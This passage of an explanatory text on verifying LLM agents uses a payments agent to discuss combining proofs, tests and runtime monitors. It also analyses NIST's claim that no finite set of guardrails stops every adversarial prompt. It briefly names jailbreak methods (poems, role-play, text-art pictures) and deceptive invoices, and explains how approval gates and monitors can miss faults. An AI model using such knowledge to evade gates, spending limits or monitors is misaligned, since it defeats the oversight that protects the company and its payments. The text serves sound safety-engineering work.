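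Updating the estimates helps only if recent events count for more than old ones. Suppose the approver goes on holiday after 100 ordinary days, and 10% of the next day's requests time out. If AgentGuard weights all requests equally, its estimate of the timeout rate rises from 1% to only 1.09%. Koohestani mentions algorithms for changing environments, and AgentGuard would need one here.

The maximum probability of success is an upper limit, because it assumes that the agent always makes the best choice. Koohestani treats it as a prediction of whether RepairAgent will succeed, but to predict what the agent will do, the model must also include how often the agent chooses each action. Koohestani acknowledges two other limitations: developers have to define the states by hand, and repeatedly checking the whole model takes a lot of computation as the model grows.

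### Different methods for different layers

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, propose dividing an agent into three layers and choosing suitable methods for each. For an unmanned aircraft, the division looks like this:

| Layer | Task | Example | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | respond quickly to the surroundings | autopilot | trials in many flight scenarios |
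| Rules | follow set rules in normal situations | Rules of the Air | model checking of the decision-making agent |
| Principles | handle situations that the rules don't cover, or where breaking one may be justified | airmanship | model checking of explicit priorities between outcomes |

The proposal uses exhaustive methods where the choices are discrete and tests where the motion is continuous. Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing the principles layer, and they thought formal methods for it were at an early stage.

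One proposal is to take an agent's requirements from the licences that people need for the same work. Simulations can assess physical skills, but a written exam would be a poor test of a program that can memorise the answers. Engineers also have to write down knowledge that nobody tests in people, such as the fact that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts.

For personal assistants that can make payments, Fisher and colleagues recommend careful testing before release and then runtime verification, with the system blocking transactions above a set limit. They would have the system allow calls to unknown numbers, because one might be an emergency, but report them to the user immediately.

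Engineers then have to combine the results from different layers. In a convoy of cars that Dennis describes, a model checker for BDI agents proved that a car never starts to join unless it believes that the leader has agreed. UPPAAL, a checker for models with clocks, proved that whenever a car receives the leader's agreement, the car behind the gap has already dropped back to make room. Together, these results suggest that no car starts to join before there is room, but this holds only if a car never believes it has received an agreement that didn't arrive.

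When methods are combined, one can also prove less than another relies on. For a search and rescue rover, Dennis and colleagues wrote a contract for each component and proved that the contracts together imply rules for the whole rover. The contract for choosing a destination covers every possible set of positions, but the model checker verified it only for particular sets.

In an LLM agent, the same language model may read an invoice, apply the company's rules and decide on exceptions, so these tasks aren't handled by separate layers. Engineers can restore some of the separation by moving the rules into ordinary code, such as a program that withholds the payment tool until an approval arrives.

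### A combined argument for the payments agent

Suppose the company adds this program, which we can call the gate, and collects three kinds of evidence that the agent satisfies S:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A proof by a model checker | The model never makes an unapproved payment | The gate controls every way to pay, and "approve" means that the approver agreed |
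| 3,000 tests with a silent approver and no failures | Fewer than 0.1% of timeouts lead to an unapproved payment, with 95% confidence | The tests resemble real timeouts, and the monitor that judges them reads correct events |
| A monitor that has reported no violations | The agent has made no unapproved payments so far | The log includes every payment, and "approve" means that the approver agreed |

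The proof covers sequences that nobody tested, the tests run the real software, and the monitor covers conditions that nobody anticipated. However, the argument still depends heavily on what "approve" means. If the software records a refusal as an approval, none of the three reveals the mistake. The tests miss it because the approver in them never refuses.

This matters when someone combines the probabilities of error. Suppose each of the three kinds of evidence has a 1% chance of missing a serious fault. All three will miss it in only one case in a million if their mistakes are independent, but in 1% of cases if the mistakes all come from the same faulty event. Unless the company knows how the mistakes are related, it can safely claim only the 1% bound.

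*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of cautious calculation for rules that depend on unreliable components, such as a detector for personal information. The method calculates an upper bound on the probability of a violation, and the bound holds however the components' mistakes are correlated. In benchmarks with agents that use terminals and other tools, the method balanced security and usefulness better than earlier work.

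The company can strengthen its argument by adding tests in which the approver refuses and by comparing bank statements with the approver's own records. The argument would still depend on the approver being the right person and not having been deceived, which S doesn't cover.

### How long the evidence lasts

Evidence about an agent applies to a particular version in particular surroundings. When something changes, some of the evidence expires:

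| Change | What the company must check again | What it can keep |
|---|---|---|
| A new language model | Test results and learnt probabilities | The proof about the gate |
| A new payment tool | Whether the gate controls it and the log records it | The proof for the existing tools, if they still work the same way |
| More frequent timeouts | The overall failure rate | The proof of S, which allows any number of timeouts |
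| Small payments no longer need approval | All conclusions about the approval rule | The model of the approver and the recorded executions |

*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* compares continued checking to a driving licence. Before release, engineers would check a driverless car's software against the rules a human driver must follow. A monitor would then check the car against the same rules on the road, and a regulator could revoke the licence if the car stopped obeying them. Continued monitoring is especially useful for agents that learn or change their own configuration.

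However, monitoring is a poor substitute for checking a planned update in advance. The company can repeat the affected proofs and tests, then release the update to a small share of customers. If even one violation would be unacceptable, the company also needs enforcement, such as a shield or a simpler controller that can take over.

### NIST's case for continuous updates

NIST, the US government's standards institute, announced in June 2026 that one of its scientists had proved that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system from every adversarial prompt. *Guardrails* here include prompt filters, tool restrictions and approval procedures. NIST recommended replacing one-time security checks with continuous monitoring and updates.

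In the paper behind the announcement, Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem due to the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. The main proof assumes that prompts can have any length and that computing power is unlimited. It works as follows:

1. Take all the prompts that a policy blocks. There are infinitely many, because adding a harmless sentence to a blocked prompt produces another, longer one that should also be blocked.
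2. Choose a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so the statement is true of some blocked prompt.
3. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of such a statement. A program could then search through all blocked prompts and all proofs, and output the first x for which the checker accepts a proof.
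4. This program needs only about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed number of bits for everything else. If n is large enough, the program is shorter than n bits but still outputs x, which contradicts the statement.

The argument shows that the checker can't verify some true statements about blocked prompts. But these statements are about the length of computer programs, and the policy already blocks those prompts, so the proof doesn't show that any harmful prompt gets through.

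A filter that blocks every prompt is a counterexample to the announced conclusion, because the theorem applies to it but no prompt can evade it. Such a filter would be useless, but the proof doesn't assume that the system is useful. The payments agent's gate is a more practical example. It checks the approver's record and never reads the prompt, so no wording can make it release a payment without approval. This assumes that the language model can't write to the record or pay in some other way.

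Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a fixed length. This version works only if there is a prompt that no program as short as the search program can output. A program can output any prompt by storing it, which takes about 32 million bits for a prompt of a million tokens at four characters each. The search program has to contain the filter, and a filter that is a language model with a billion parameters takes billions of bits. The search program is then longer than a program that stores the prompt, so there is no contradiction.

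The recommendation has three parts: teams that search for new attacks, updates that block the attacks they find, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This recommendation doesn't follow from the theorem. Even if the announced conclusion were correct, it would apply equally to every updated set of guardrails, so it couldn't show that updates improve security. Vassilev claims only that adding newly discovered attacks to the policy "may be effective".

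The practical evidence is a much better reason to follow NIST's advice. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks on LLM agents succeeded almost every time, and lists methods such as hiding a request in a poem, a role-play or a picture made of text characters. Attackers can keep inventing new methods, so passing last year's tests is weak evidence that an agent will withstand next year's attacks. NIST aims to make successful attacks too expensive for most attackers.

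For the payments agent, this means searching regularly for invoices that deceive the language model or the approver, and testing each change to the filters for new mistakes. A daily spending limit, enforced by ordinary code, would cap the loss from an unforeseen attack.
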